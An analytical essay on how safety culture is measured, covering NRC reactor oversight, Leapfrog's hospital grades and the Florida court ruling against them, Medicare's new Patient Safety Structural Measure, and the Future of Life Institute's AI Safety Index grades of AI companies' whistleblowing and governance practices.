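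Publishing the grade would not necessarily have prevented the damage, since the NRC's published assessment was wrong. One case also cannot show how often INPO's visits prevent accidents. But in this case two separate systems of oversight, one much more open than the other, were not enough to get the corrosion dealt with before it became severe.

Both organisations changed their methods afterwards. In 2003 INPO began a programme of visits focused on leaks and corrosion in the reactor's cooling system, and in 2004 it issued principles for a strong safety culture. The NRC cites Davis-Besse as one reason it gave culture a larger place in its oversight of reactors.

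### How the NRC judges culture

The NRC's non-binding 2011 policy statement lists nine traits of a good safety culture, such as a questioning attitude, prompt correction of problems and an environment where people can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC, INPO and others later added sound decision-making as a tenth trait for reactors.

In practice, the NRC assesses safety culture through its inspections. An inspector who finds a fault also asks whether some aspect of culture was a significant cause. For example, if a technician skips a test because the supervisor wants the job finished by evening, the inspector records the missed test as a finding and can attach the cultural cause to it. The NRC calls such a cause a cross-cutting aspect because the same weakness could affect many kinds of work.

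The agency then looks for patterns. Under the October 2024 version of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, a plant has a "cross-cutting theme" if, within a year, it has six findings that share an aspect, 20 findings about human performance in general, or 12 about how it identifies and fixes problems. A single finding in 18 months is enough if it concerns staff's freedom to raise concerns. If a theme persists through three consecutive assessments, the NRC may ask the plant to assess its own culture.

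It is harder to review whether workers feel free to speak up, because frightened workers make few complaints. Inspectors ask about this when they review how the plant handles problems. Workers can also take allegations directly to the NRC, and the officials who oversee the allegations programme report anything significant to the regional offices before each plant's annual assessment.

The NRC looks more closely at culture as a plant's general performance gets worse.

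| Plant's position | What happens about safety culture |
|---|---|
| Column 1, routine oversight | Inspectors note cultural causes of findings and may read the plant's own culture assessments |
| Column 2 | Inspectors check that the plant considered culture when it explained its problems |
| Column 3 | The NRC may request an independent assessment if the plant overlooked a cultural cause |
| Column 4 | The plant is expected to get a third-party assessment, and the NRC also makes its own |

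The assessors in an independent assessment can work for the company being assessed, provided they have no authority over the areas they examine. A third-party assessment must be done by people from outside the company.

The NRC does not require plants to survey their staff routinely, and its published indicators do not include a safety culture score. Companies assess their own cultures voluntarily under industry guidelines. The agency does not oppose surveys in principle, since its inspector general has surveyed NRC staff about safety culture since 1998. The NRC defends its approach to plants as objective, predictable and based on performance. A mandatory survey would not fit that description well, because its results would depend on what staff were willing to write down and on how managers had prepared staff to answer. This may be partly why the NRC has not required one, though the agency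 does not give this as a reason.

The count of cross-cutting findings is the closest thing the NRC has to a numerical indicator of safety culture. Because inspectors supply the data, a plant cannot improve the count by coaching staff to answer a questionnaire. But it can dispute a finding or its supposed cause, and it has most reason to do so when it already has five findings of the same kind. The method is also slow, because a pattern appears only after a weak culture has contributed to several faults and inspectors have found them.

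The count also depends on how long inspectors look. If the NRC's planned 38% cut in routine inspection hours reduces findings proportionally, a plant that would have had eight findings with the same cause will have about five. Unless the NRC lowers its threshold of six findings, that plant will no longer show a theme, even if its culture is just as weak.

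## Hospital safety grades built on self-reported culture practices

Neither the NRC nor INPO publishes a safety culture score for nuclear plants, but American hospitals have had something close to one since 2012. That year the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospitals for patients and employers, began giving them letter grades, which could depend partly on what a hospital reported about its own efforts to manage culture. Many hospitals also give their staff the federal AHRQ survey of safety culture, but those results mostly stay private. In the early 2010s the two measures gave very different results.

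### The staff survey

The 2014 edition of AHRQ's voluntary database held results from 653 hospitals. Smith, Yount and Sorra (2017), in *Exploring relationships between hospital patient safety culture and Consumer Reports safety scores*, asked 419 of them for permission to link their results to a public safety rating. Only 164 agreed, so the sample may over-represent hospitals with good results.

The 140,316 staff who answered at those hospitals were more positive about some topics than others. On average, 81% of answers about teamwork within a unit were positive, but only 44% of answers about whether staff can make a mistake without having it held against them. On that topic, hospitals ranged from 30% to 68%. The scores were not so close to the maximum that good and bad hospitals looked alike.

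Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and services, rated hospitals from 0 to 100 on infections, readmissions, deaths, use of scans and patients' accounts of how well staff explained medicines and discharge. Hospitals with average survey scores 5 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher tended to be rated about 2 points higher. The average survey score was most clearly linked to the patients' accounts. It had no significant relationship with infections, readmissions or deaths, although hospitals with higher scores on four of the survey's 12 topics tended to have fewer infections.

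Patients fill in a separate questionnaire, so managers could not have created that link by coaching their staff. This is some evidence that staff answers were meaningful when hospitals had little to gain from better scores. The study was not designed to detect coaching, so it does not show how staff would answer if a public ranking or their managers' pay depended on the result. A better test would follow the same hospitals before and after the stakes rose, and check whether survey scores improved while patients' answers and infection rates did not.

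### Points for reporting a practice

Leapfrog has run a voluntary hospital survey since 2001. Since 2012 it has combined the answers with Medicare data to grade hospitals from A to F twice a year, according to a court order in the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026). It grades nearly 3,000 hospitals, according to the Miami Herald's *Hospital watchdog ordered to delete bad safety grades in Florida. Here's why* (2026). Hospitals can pay to use a good grade in their advertising, and insurers pay for the data.

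The survey once covered eight "safe practices". Some concerned culture directly, such as having leaders set up systems to promote safety, or measuring the hospital's culture and acting on the results. The eight practices made up nearly a quarter of the grade for hospitals that reported on them.

Hospitals earned points by reporting that they had adopted a practice. In *Honesty May Not Be the Best Policy for Hospital Safety Grades*, Gavin quotes the researcher Jennifer Meddings as explaining that the score did not depend on whether staff followed the protocols. On hand hygiene, hospitals reported having hand-washing protocols, not how often staff washed their hands. The practice scores therefore relied on hospitals' own attestations, as does the federal government's newer safety score for hospitals.

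Meddings, Shawna Smith and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined these scores in a 2017 study in the journal *Medical Care*. They used data from 2013, when 1,089 hospitals reported on their safe practices. On all but one of the practices, more than half of the hospitals gave themselves a perfect score.

Around the same time, fewer than half of the answers to AHRQ's questions about blame were positive. The samples differ, but both results could be true of the same hospital. A hospital that surveys its staff, learns that they fear blame and presents the figures to its board can truthfully report that it measures its culture and acts on the results.

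The Michigan researchers compared the practice scores with figures that Medicare requires. They began with two ratios of a hospital's actual infections to the number statisticians would expect there. One covered bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into large veins) and the other urinary infections from catheters. None of the practice scores had a significant relationship with either ratio.

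They also checked whether Medicare had penalised each hospital for readmissions or for conditions that patients acquired during their stay. Only one practice, concerning feedback and apparently the one about measuring culture, was linked to the penalty for acquired conditions. Hospitals that scored higher on it had lower odds of that penalty (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.97). But eight practices and four outcomes make 32 comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

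These results are weaker evidence against the practices themselves than they may appear. When most hospitals have the top score, there is little variation to compare with infection rates. Good leadership could also prevent falls or medication errors without affecting two particular kinds of infection. The researchers' main conclusion, as AHRQ PSNet's *Dissecting Leapfrog* summarises it, was only that Leapfrog's data gave a limited assessment of a hospital's performance.

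### The price of an imperfect report

Leapfrog compared each hospital's practice scores with the average for all the hospitals that reported, so admitting a weakness lowers a hospital's grade more when most others report perfect scores. Suppose ten hospitals report on one practice, and the grade is based on how many standard deviations each score is from the average. If five report 100 and five report 80, the average is 90 and the standard deviation is 10, so the first group gets +1 and the second gets −1. If nine report 100 and one reports 80, the average is 98 and the standard deviation is 6, so the nine get +0.33 each and the last hospital gets −3. A hospital that honestly reports 80 is penalized three times as heavily in the second case, even though its practices are no worse.

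The Michigan researchers simulated this choice for 1,080 hospitals that had not reported their safe practices. They gave each hospital invented practice scores, kept its other results the same and recalculated its grade.

| Practice scores given to the hospitals | Change in grade |
|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 98% fell by at least one letter |
| 10th percentile | 54% fell by at least one letter |
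| Median | 49% rose by at least one letter |
| Highest | 54% rose by at least one letter |

Raising the score from the median to the highest improved the grades of very few additional hospitals, because the median was already close to perfect. Reducing it to the 10th percentile lowered the grades of more than half of the hospitals by a letter. A hospital with gaps in its safety culture practices could therefore report them and risk a worse grade, skip the survey, or exaggerate.

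Gavin suggests that hospitals with less-than-perfect practices were probably better off not completing the survey, and that those with perfect scores gained little by completing it. The simulation supports the first claim for hospitals well below the median. The second claim is harder to accept, since about half of the hospitals would have raised their grade by at least one letter by reporting a typical score.

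Hospitals had a strong incentive to exaggerate, but that is not evidence that they did. Ready (2017), in *Self-Reported Quality Measures Don't Add Up, Study Says*, reports another explanation from the researchers, that hospitals with high scores may have been more willing to share them. Hospitals can also improve. In Leapfrog Group's *Significant 10-Year National Trends on Measures in the Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade* (2022), the average score for computerised prescribing rises from 11 to 87 between 2012 and 2022, and the score for specialist doctors in intensive care from 18 to 67. A prescribing system is harder to fake than a commitment from leaders, so a good part of that rise is probably real. Someone would have to visit a sample of the hospitals to find out how many of the perfect culture scores were accurate.

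By 2024 Leapfrog had reduced the eight practices to three, which covered leadership of safety culture, measuring culture and acting on the results, and nursing staff. Together they made up 11% of the grade, less than half the earlier share. But the average weight of each practice rose slightly, from about 3% to 3.7%, so admitting to a weak culture programme could still hurt a hospital's grade.

### Grades for hospitals that did not take part

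Leapfrog also graded hospitals that skipped its survey, filling in their scores for computerised prescribing, barcode checks on medicines, intensive care staffing and hand hygiene. Under Leapfrog Group's *Safety Grade Methodology Spring 2024* (2024), it used the hospital's most recent score if there was one. Otherwise, it used the average for similar hospitals on all of these measures except intensive care staffing.

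Participating hospitals scored very well on the four measures, with an average total of 362 out of 400 in spring 2025, so a hospital with poor practices could have gained by withholding its answers and receiving a score near the average.

In autumn 2024 Leapfrog stopped giving hospitals with no recent scores the average and instead gave them roughly the lowest score that any participant had received on each measure. These hospitals got 15, 25, 5 and 15 on the four measures, a total of 60 out of 400, although no participating hospital had scored that low on all four.

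Leapfrog had no other source for the culture practices, so it left them out when grading a non-participant and spread their 11% of the grade over the remaining measures of how a hospital works. This made the effect larger by raising the weight of the four filled-in scores from 24% of the total to 31%.

There is a reasonable argument for treating a hospital's failure to report as a bad sign. If reporting takes little effort, hospitals with above-average practices will report, so readers can infer that the rest are below average. The best of the remaining hospitals then have a reason to report too, and this continues until only the worst don't report. Leapfrog's staff similarly assumed that hospitals that did not report probably had poor practices.

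The argument fails if reporting takes a lot of work, because good hospitals may then not report either. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, testified that the survey took about two weeks of staff time. Five Florida hospitals dropped out during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they were short of resources. They last took part in 2021, when they scored 370 out of 400 on the same four measures. Those scores were self-reported and several years old, but Leapfrog had done no analysis to show that non-participants performed worse on the measures whose scores it filled in.

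### The Florida ruling

The five hospitals, which belong to Tenet Healthcare, sued Leapfrog in April 2025. At least four of them had dropped at least one letter grade after the method changed (the text and the table in the court's order are inconsistent about the fifth). After a five-day trial, District Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled on 6 March 2026 that Leapfrog had broken Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices.

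The finding of unfairness relied heavily on Leapfrog's own emails. Patrick Romano, a member of the expert panel that advised on the grades, had described the plan as a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation". Binder had predicted that assigning the lowest score would give hospitals a major incentive to take part. A programme manager agreed that the assigned scores were "mathematically arbitrary". Participation rose from 73% to 79% after the change, and the judge took this as a sign that the pressure had worked. But participation had already risen from 64% in 2023 to 73% before the change, so other causes may explain some of the growth.

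The judge considered Leapfrog deceptive because it told patients that the grade reflected safety and not whether a hospital had completed the survey. A footnote disclosed that Leapfrog had assigned a score, but the hospitals' marketing expert testified that it took 23 clicks to reach. Only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that explained the method. Leapfrog had also called the method peer-reviewed, which it was not.

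Some patients acted on the grades. A man with an open finger fracture left West Boca Medical Center against medical advice after his daughter looked up its grade, and the hospital's record made at the time gives the Leapfrog reviews as his reason. Hospital executives also blamed the grades for a fall in walk-in visits to their emergency departments. They had an interest in saying so, but at West Boca walk-in visits fell by about 15%, while ambulance arrivals, where patients do not choose the hospital, fell by only 3%.

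The ruling does not establish that the five hospitals were safe. Leapfrog's expert removed the four disputed scores, spread their weight over the other measures and found that the hospitals still got poor grades. The hospitals' expert gave them average scores for all seven missing survey measures and reached a different conclusion. Middlebrooks found neither analysis conclusive, and thought it mattered little legally which was right, because patients would take any grade as a measure of actual performance. Even an analysis by the hospitals' own quality director suggested only that they could have received Cs.

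In Leapfrog's reply, *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder*, Binder (2026) objected that the trial had focused on one detail of the method and ignored a "mountain of evidence" that the hospitals were harming patients. Even if that is true, it does not justify the method. A hospital may deserve a poor grade for its infection rate and still fairly object to a grade that partly reflects an unanswered questionnaire.

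The injunction covers only the five hospitals. Leapfrog had to withdraw the hospitals' last three grades and tell its paying customers that a court had found those grades deceptive. Bloomberg Law's corrected report, *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026), says the ban on new grades applies to the current scoring system, whereas Binder described it as a ban on grading the hospitals at all.

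The practical difference may be small. For these hospitals, the order bars Leapfrog from filling in missing answers, using different weights for non-participants, or otherwise lowering a grade because a hospital withheld data. That seems to leave only a grade based on data available for every hospital, mostly from Medicare. The Michigan researchers had already recommended giving such data more weight. But Medicare data offered no substitute for the culture practices, so such a grade would leave out safety culture.

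Leapfrog also chose to stop grading other non-participants because, as Binder explained in Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*, it does not pick and choose between hospitals. Its spring 2026 report left about 450 hospitals without a grade, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*. Patients no longer see a misleading F, but a hospital that expects a poor grade can now avoid one by skipping the survey, even if its Medicare infection figures are bad.

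### The free-speech defence and the appeal

Leapfrog's main defence is the First Amendment right to free speech. Binder argued that Americans have a right to hear Leapfrog's expert opinion of a hospital, and that the ruling would let businesses in Florida sue over any rating they disliked, from Moody's credit ratings to Yelp's restaurant reviews. But the ruling is narrower than that, because Middlebrooks objected to presenting assigned numbers as measured safety and to using them to force hospitals to take part. Replacing the grade with a label such as "did not take part" would avoid the false impression and still let patients draw their own conclusions.

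Leapfrog asked Middlebrooks to reconsider, and he refused on 17 June. Twenter (2026), in *Leapfrog's bid to undo safety grade ruling rejected, $10.5M fee fight deferred*, lists the three arguments he rejected:

- that the grades are opinions, which the First Amendment protects;
- that the hospitals had to prove "actual malice", meaning that Leapfrog knew its statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility;
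- that the injunction is a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone publishes it.

The trial judge also postponed a dispute over the hospitals' $10.5 million in legal fees until after the appeal. In June he had only declined to change his own ruling, although WUSF's headline described that decision as a denial of the appeal. Deciding the appeal is up to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

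That appeal is still pending. The Leapfrog Group (2026) announced that it had filed its opening brief on 10 September. Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reports that large news companies have since backed Leapfrog because they fear the case could have broad consequences for the press. The Eleventh Circuit's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the hospitals until 13 November to respond and Leapfrog until 18 December to reply.

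Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a second case in November 2026. Gay (2026), in *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*, reports that the state is suing Leapfrog and Binder in Seminole County for giving non-participants the lowest possible scores without supporting data. Uthmeier also accuses Leapfrog of lying to patients by calling its ratings peer-reviewed, according to Mayer (2026), in *Florida AG sues Leapfrog, says misleading hospital safety grades influenced patients' care*. The state relies on much the same facts as the Tenet hospitals did, so a decision for Leapfrog in the Eleventh Circuit could weaken the state's case.

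## The US government's safety culture score for hospitals

Leapfrog had no source of information on culture practices at hospitals that skipped its survey, so it left those practices out of their grades. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, now collects similar information from most acute care hospitals. Its Patient Safety Structural Measure consists of 25 yes-or-no statements about how a hospital manages safety, and CMS converts the answers into a public score from 0 to 5.

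CMS adopted the measure in August 2024. Hospitals first submitted their answers in April and May 2026, describing their practices in 2025. A hospital that does not answer loses part of its annual increase in Medicare payment rates, which CMS (2026) set at 2.3% for the 2027 fiscal year. A hospital that answers "no" to all 25 items keeps the full increase, but its published score is zero. Children's, psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals are exempt, according to a 2024 explainer by the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts.

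### What hospitals attest to

The statements fall into five domains of five statements each.

| Domain | One of its statements, shortened |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Executives and board members hear of a confirmed serious safety event within three business days |
| Planning and policy | The hospital has a plan for the safety of its own workforce |
| Culture and learning | A dedicated team analyses serious safety events |
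| Accountability and transparency | Staff can report events and near misses confidentially, and get feedback |
| Patients and families | A council of patients and relatives advises on safety |

A hospital could satisfy many of the statements in form only. One is that safety takes up "at least 20% of the regular board agenda and discussion time", which is 24 minutes of a two-hour meeting. Workforce safety, risk assessments and infection outbreaks all count, so a board secretary could reach 24 minutes by moving existing items under a safety heading. An executive could also fill the time by reading out slides, without any discussion among the directors.

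Another statement commits the hospital to a "culture of safety survey using a validated instrument" every year, or every two years with shorter surveys of particular units in between. The hospital must share the results with its board and staff and use them to reduce harm, but the statement sets no minimum score or response rate. Managers could survey staff in a busy week, email a summary of the few replies, and credit the survey with a change they had already planned. In the years between full surveys, they could survey the units where they expect good answers.

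A third statement covers "written policies and protocols to cultivate a just culture", meaning one that treats honest mistakes differently from recklessness. A hospital can copy such a policy from another hospital while its supervisors keep blaming people for mistakes.

CMS gives hospitals considerable freedom to interpret the statements. According to Quality Reporting Center's *Frequently Asked Questions For Patient Safety Structural Measure*, a guide to the rules for hospitals, each hospital decides whether its survey counts as validated, how often to hold "regular" staff assessments and which measures to use to track its response to harm. CMS wants hospitals to adopt whatever works best in their circumstances.

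The guide also allows a "yes" if the hospital did the activity or introduced the practice at any time in the year, and gives the example of a hospital that begins displaying safety figures in June. So a hospital that first gave safety 20% of its board's time in December could probably answer "yes" for the whole year. The rule encourages hospitals to start a practice late in the year instead of waiting until January, but it also gives a last-minute change the same credit as a long-standing habit.

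Some statements are harder to satisfy only on paper. One requires the hospital to work with a patient safety organisation on a federal list, which an outsider could confirm with a phone call. At the other extreme, a hospital attests that its board "prioritizes safety as a core value", which hardly any record could disprove. More exact wording makes a false answer easier to detect, but it also lets managers see the minimum they have to do.

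### How one missing practice costs a point

A hospital gets one point for each domain in which it answers "yes" to all five statements, and no points for the others. Hospitals with the same number of "no" answers can therefore get very different scores. With *m* "no" answers, the highest possible score is 5 minus *m*/5 (with *m*/5 rounded up to a whole number), and the lowest is 5 − *m*, or zero if *m* is more than 5.

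| "Yes" answers | "No" answers | Highest possible score | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 23 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 22 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 21 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

A hospital with 20 of the 25 practices scores 4 if the five it lacks are all in one domain, and 0 if it lacks one in each of the five domains. In the second case it scores lower than a hospital that has only five practices, all in the same domain.

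A hospital that lacks only one practice in a domain has the strongest reason to exaggerate. Suppose its board spends 18% of its time on safety, a little under 22 minutes of a two-hour meeting, and the hospital meets the other four leadership statements. If it honestly answers "no" on board time, it scores zero for leadership, the same as a hospital whose board never discusses safety. It would earn the full point if the board spent another two and a half minutes on safety, or if the hospital counted the time generously.

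A hospital with two gaps in a domain can't raise its score by closing only one, or by lying about only one. This gives it less reason to hide either gap, but also less reason to fix them one at a time. A hospital short of money can raise its score most cheaply by finishing whichever domain is nearly complete, even if a gap elsewhere is more dangerous.

The best argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that the practices in a domain may depend on each other. Quality Reporting Center's *Patient Safety Structural Measure Quick Reference Guide* (2024) describes the statements as complementary. A confidential reporting system is of little use if nobody acts on the reports, and partial credit would let hospitals collect the easy points and ignore the rest. This argument applies better to some domains than others. A plan to stop staff slipping on wet floors can work without a public strategy on patient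 safety, though both belong to the planning domain.

Hospitals that share a Medicare certification number also share a score. Each answers separately, and CMS uses the lowest total. In an example from CDC's *Patient Safety Structural Measure Protocol* (2026), which sets out the rules for the federal system that collects the answers, one hospital scores 4 and its partner scores 2, so both are publicly scored 2. As with a team prize for an injury-free year, one hospital's honesty can hurt the others. The shared score can also make the hospitals look better than they are. If one completes the first three domains and the other completes the last three, the public sees a 3, although only one domain is complete at both.

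### The case for measuring structures

A structural measure describes how an organisation is set up, whereas an outcome measure counts results such as infections or deaths. CMS says it created the new measure because hospitals still harm patients at significant rates after two decades of safety projects, and because reducing harm requires changes to whole systems. The Betsy Lehman Center says CMS hopes publicity will motivate hospital leaders to invest more in safety culture.

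Supporters make two further arguments in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *New ‘structural’ patient safety measure for hospitals*. Tejal Gandhi, an executive at Press Ganey, which sells hospitals tools for improving patients' experience, calls the measure a shift from lagging to leading indicators. An infection count rises after patients have been harmed, but a hospital that lacks a team to analyse serious events can set one up before patients are harmed. Beth Daley Ullem, co-founder of the advocacy group Patients for Patient Safety US, points out that patients could not find out which hospitals followed these practices, and that CMS and the bodies that license and accredit hospitals did not know either.

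Ullem's argument is strong, but it depends on honest answers. Gandhi's depends on the practices preventing harm rather than merely preceding it. CMS wrote in 2018 that structural measures indicate a hospital's capacity to provide good care, and that how the measures are implemented is key to making them meaningful. CDC's *Patient Safety Structural Measure (PSSM)* goes further and describes the measure as helping to identify hospitals that have a system and culture for patient safety, but without outside checks it can only identify hospitals that say they have them.

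The American Hospital Association opposed the measure, arguing that the statements duplicated or contradicted other regulations and that CMS had not tested them enough. It preferred outcome measures, which let hospitals choose their own methods instead of requiring practices that may have little effect on patients.

The objection about outcomes is reasonable, even though hospitals have an obvious interest in avoiding a new public score. The Michigan study of Leapfrog's self-reported practices weakly supports the objection. But serious harm can be too rare at a small hospital for outcome measures to distinguish bad management from bad luck.

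In *CMS Moving to Address Patient Harm with Additional Measures* (2024), an article for hospital risk managers, the lawyer Danielle Gordet warns that, to comply, hospitals may need to pay outside firms to run the culture survey or build a display of safety figures. She also says that answering "no" could damage a hospital's reputation, and recommends a task force to make sure the hospital can satisfy every statement. She would bring together human resources, risk managers, compliance staff and senior executives for the just culture policy.

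Such a task force could well introduce useful practices, but its goal would be to give 25 "yes" answers that the hospital could defend, which is not quite the same as making the hospital safer. The four groups Gordet names for the just culture policy do not include the nurses and doctors who would know whether people still get blamed for mistakes. One law firm's advice is only weak evidence of what most hospitals did.

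### Attestation as a form of regulation

Attestation, which relies largely on hospitals' word, is far cheaper than sending inspectors to every hospital. It can also have some effect without inspectors, because somebody has to look up how long the board spent on safety before answering, and may find that it was too little. An executive who has approved a "yes" will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know.

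CMS sensibly cuts payments only to hospitals that don't report. This brings in hospitals that would never volunteer, which Leapfrog struggled to do, and CMS does not have to invent scores for those that stay out. A hospital that honestly reports a zero loses no Medicare money. But Gordet's colleague Robert Slavkin notes that CMS could later use the score in programmes that adjust payments for quality, and hospitals would then gain financially as a direct result of exaggerating.

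CMS has not described any check specific to these answers. Its guide covers how to score and submit them but does not mention audits. CMS does check hospitals' quality data more generally, and it selected some hospitals for these checks at random and targeted others (Quality Reporting Center, 2026). It is unclear from the Center's notices whether the checks cover the 25 statements. Hospitals also submit a general acknowledgement that their data are accurate and complete, but this is another attestation.

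A knowingly false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, which should deter hospitals from making up answers. It deters generous interpretation much less, because a hospital that held a token survey or copied a policy has a plausible defence. Walter Cardin's prosecutors could compare his injury classifications with medical records, whereas an investigator checking a hospital's answers could use board minutes and survey files but would have trouble proving that a discussion was not serious.

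Staff and patients could do some of the checking if they knew what their hospital had claimed. CMS told the Association of Health Care Journalists that it did not plan to publish domain scores or answers to individual statements. A score of 5 still reveals every answer, because it requires 25 "yes" answers. If a nurse at such a hospital knows that it has run no culture survey for years, she can tell that one of the answers is false. She couldn't tell if the hospital had scored 4, because it might have admitted that it ran no survey. Publishing all 25 answers would let her check, and would show patients what a low-scoring hospital lacks.

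Some supporters seem aware that hospitals might comply only on paper. A group of patient volunteers at Patients for Patient Safety US is urging hospitals to "authentically adopt" the measure.

### The first scores

CMS planned to publish the first scores in its October 2026 release of hospital data. That release reached Care Compare, Medicare's public comparison website, on 12 November, according to HCAHPS Online's *What's New* (2026), a news page for Medicare's patient survey. By early December, no published analysis had surfaced that gave the distribution of scores or the share of hospitals with 5 points, or that compared scores with patient outcomes. The distribution may already be on Care Compare, since Quality Reporting Center's *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide* (2026) lists the percentage of hospitals at each score among the figures to display.

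For comparison with that distribution, suppose every hospital answers honestly and has a 90% chance of having each practice, independently of the others. Each hospital would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of completing any given domain, so the average score would be about 3. Only 7% of hospitals (0.9²⁵) would score 5. If the chance of having each practice were 95%, 28% of hospitals would score 5.

Good practices probably cluster in well-run hospitals, which would raise the share with top scores. But if most hospitals report a 5, either nearly all follow nearly all the practices or many have rated their own practices generously. The score would then have topped out in its first year, much as Leapfrog's self-reported culture practices did.

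Researchers can compare the scores with outcomes fairly easily. Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Public Reporting Preview Quick Reference Guide* (2026) lists infection rates and patient survey results for 2025, the same year the attestations cover. The first comparison will be hard to interpret, because a practice introduced in December 2025 could not have prevented infections earlier that year. A more useful test would check whether patients at hospitals whose scores rise over the next few years suffer less harm than patients at hospitals whose scores stay the same.

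## Ratings and laws that already touch safety culture at AI developers

Ratings and laws for AI developers address safety culture less directly than Medicare's 25 statements about hospital safety do. A nonprofit grades the companies partly on how they treat staff who raise concerns, and several new laws require developers to publish safety policies or protect whistleblowers. Most of the evidence comes from documents the developers write themselves, and some comes from journalists and former employees.

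### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives AI companies letter grades twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The latest edition, from July, covers nine companies. In a two-page summary, the institute says one of its aims is to create "reputational pressure" to meet higher standards.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using published documents, news reports and a questionnaire they sent to the companies in April. Seven outside experts, six of them academics, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much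 the experts disagreed.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade (score) | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C- | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | 0.0 | Yes, except on whistleblowing |
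| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | 0.5 | No |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 | No |

Three companies narrowly missed a better grade. Anthropic needed an overall score of 2.7 for a B-, OpenAI needed 2.3 for a C+ and xAI needed 0.7 for a D-. Raising one domain grade by a third of a letter adds about 0.05 to the overall score, which would have been roughly enough for any of them. Three of the four indicators in the governance domain concern whistleblowing, so a better whistleblowing policy could plausibly make that difference.

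### What the index counts as culture

The institute concedes that its focus on documents "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The three whistleblowing indicators come closest to measuring safety culture. They cover whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Each company's safety framework is its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models, and the experts also received a summary of what these frameworks promise about culture, such as protection from retaliation.

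The institute's staff rated each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. They took most of these from international standards and added some for AI, such as protection for employees who report that their company has broken its own safety framework. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 10 on at least three of the four AI items. The companies scored much lower on what happens after a report. Only OpenAI scored any points for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days, and no company scored any for monitoring whether the person who reported suffers retaliation in the following year.

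All nine companies also scored zero for tracking how well their systems work, for example by counting reports, appeals and retaliation cases. Some large companies in other industries publish such figures every year, and the institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of transparency. Similar figures from AI companies would be some of the best available evidence on whether their staff use the channels that the policies describe.

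Some of the ratings look debatable. For example, Anthropic scored zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although according to another part of the index, complaints about the executive in charge of its safety framework go to at least one board member. Full marks on that item would have raised Anthropic's policy score by a quarter of a point, nearly as much as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

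The third indicator, on reporting culture, covers behaviour. The institute's description of good practice includes leaders who praise internal critics, no credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months, and few leaks because the company deals with problems internally. However, few leaks could also mean that staff are afraid to leak.

The cases also vary in how much they have to do with AI safety. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. An engineer claims that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his claim. The index also includes the case of a Google sales employee who complained about a manager's sexual boasting to clients. A judge dismissed all three of her claims, and her case is little evidence of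 how Google would treat an engineer worried about a dangerous model.

The experts looked beyond the written policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had nearly equal policy scores, but their governance grades were B, C- and C. Differences in legal structure may explain part of this gap. The experts also marked Meta down for suppressing dissent, although its written policy was reasonable. Because the experts consider conduct, a company can't as easily raise its governance grade by redrafting a policy, but they can consider only disputes that become public. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation. Some experts thought this left little to evaluate, while others noted the clean record.

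### Companies that do not answer

Five of the nine companies completed the questionnaire, which had 16 questions on whistleblowing. The index also counts answering it as a separate indicator in its information-sharing domain.

When the institute's staff found no information on a whistleblowing item, they gave it zero, so a company that discloses nothing scores the same as one that has no policy. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy and scored 0.5. Google DeepMind has not published its policy either, but it described the policy in the questionnaire and scored 5.6, which is most of the available credit and slightly more than OpenAI got with a public policy.

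Leapfrog lost in court partly because it presented the scores it had assigned to non-participating hospitals as a measure of their safety. The Future of Life Institute is more open about its method. It states the zero rule beside the scores, labels the companies that did not answer in its main results table, and publishes the answers it received. It also admits that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Readers who see only an F in a news report will not have this information.

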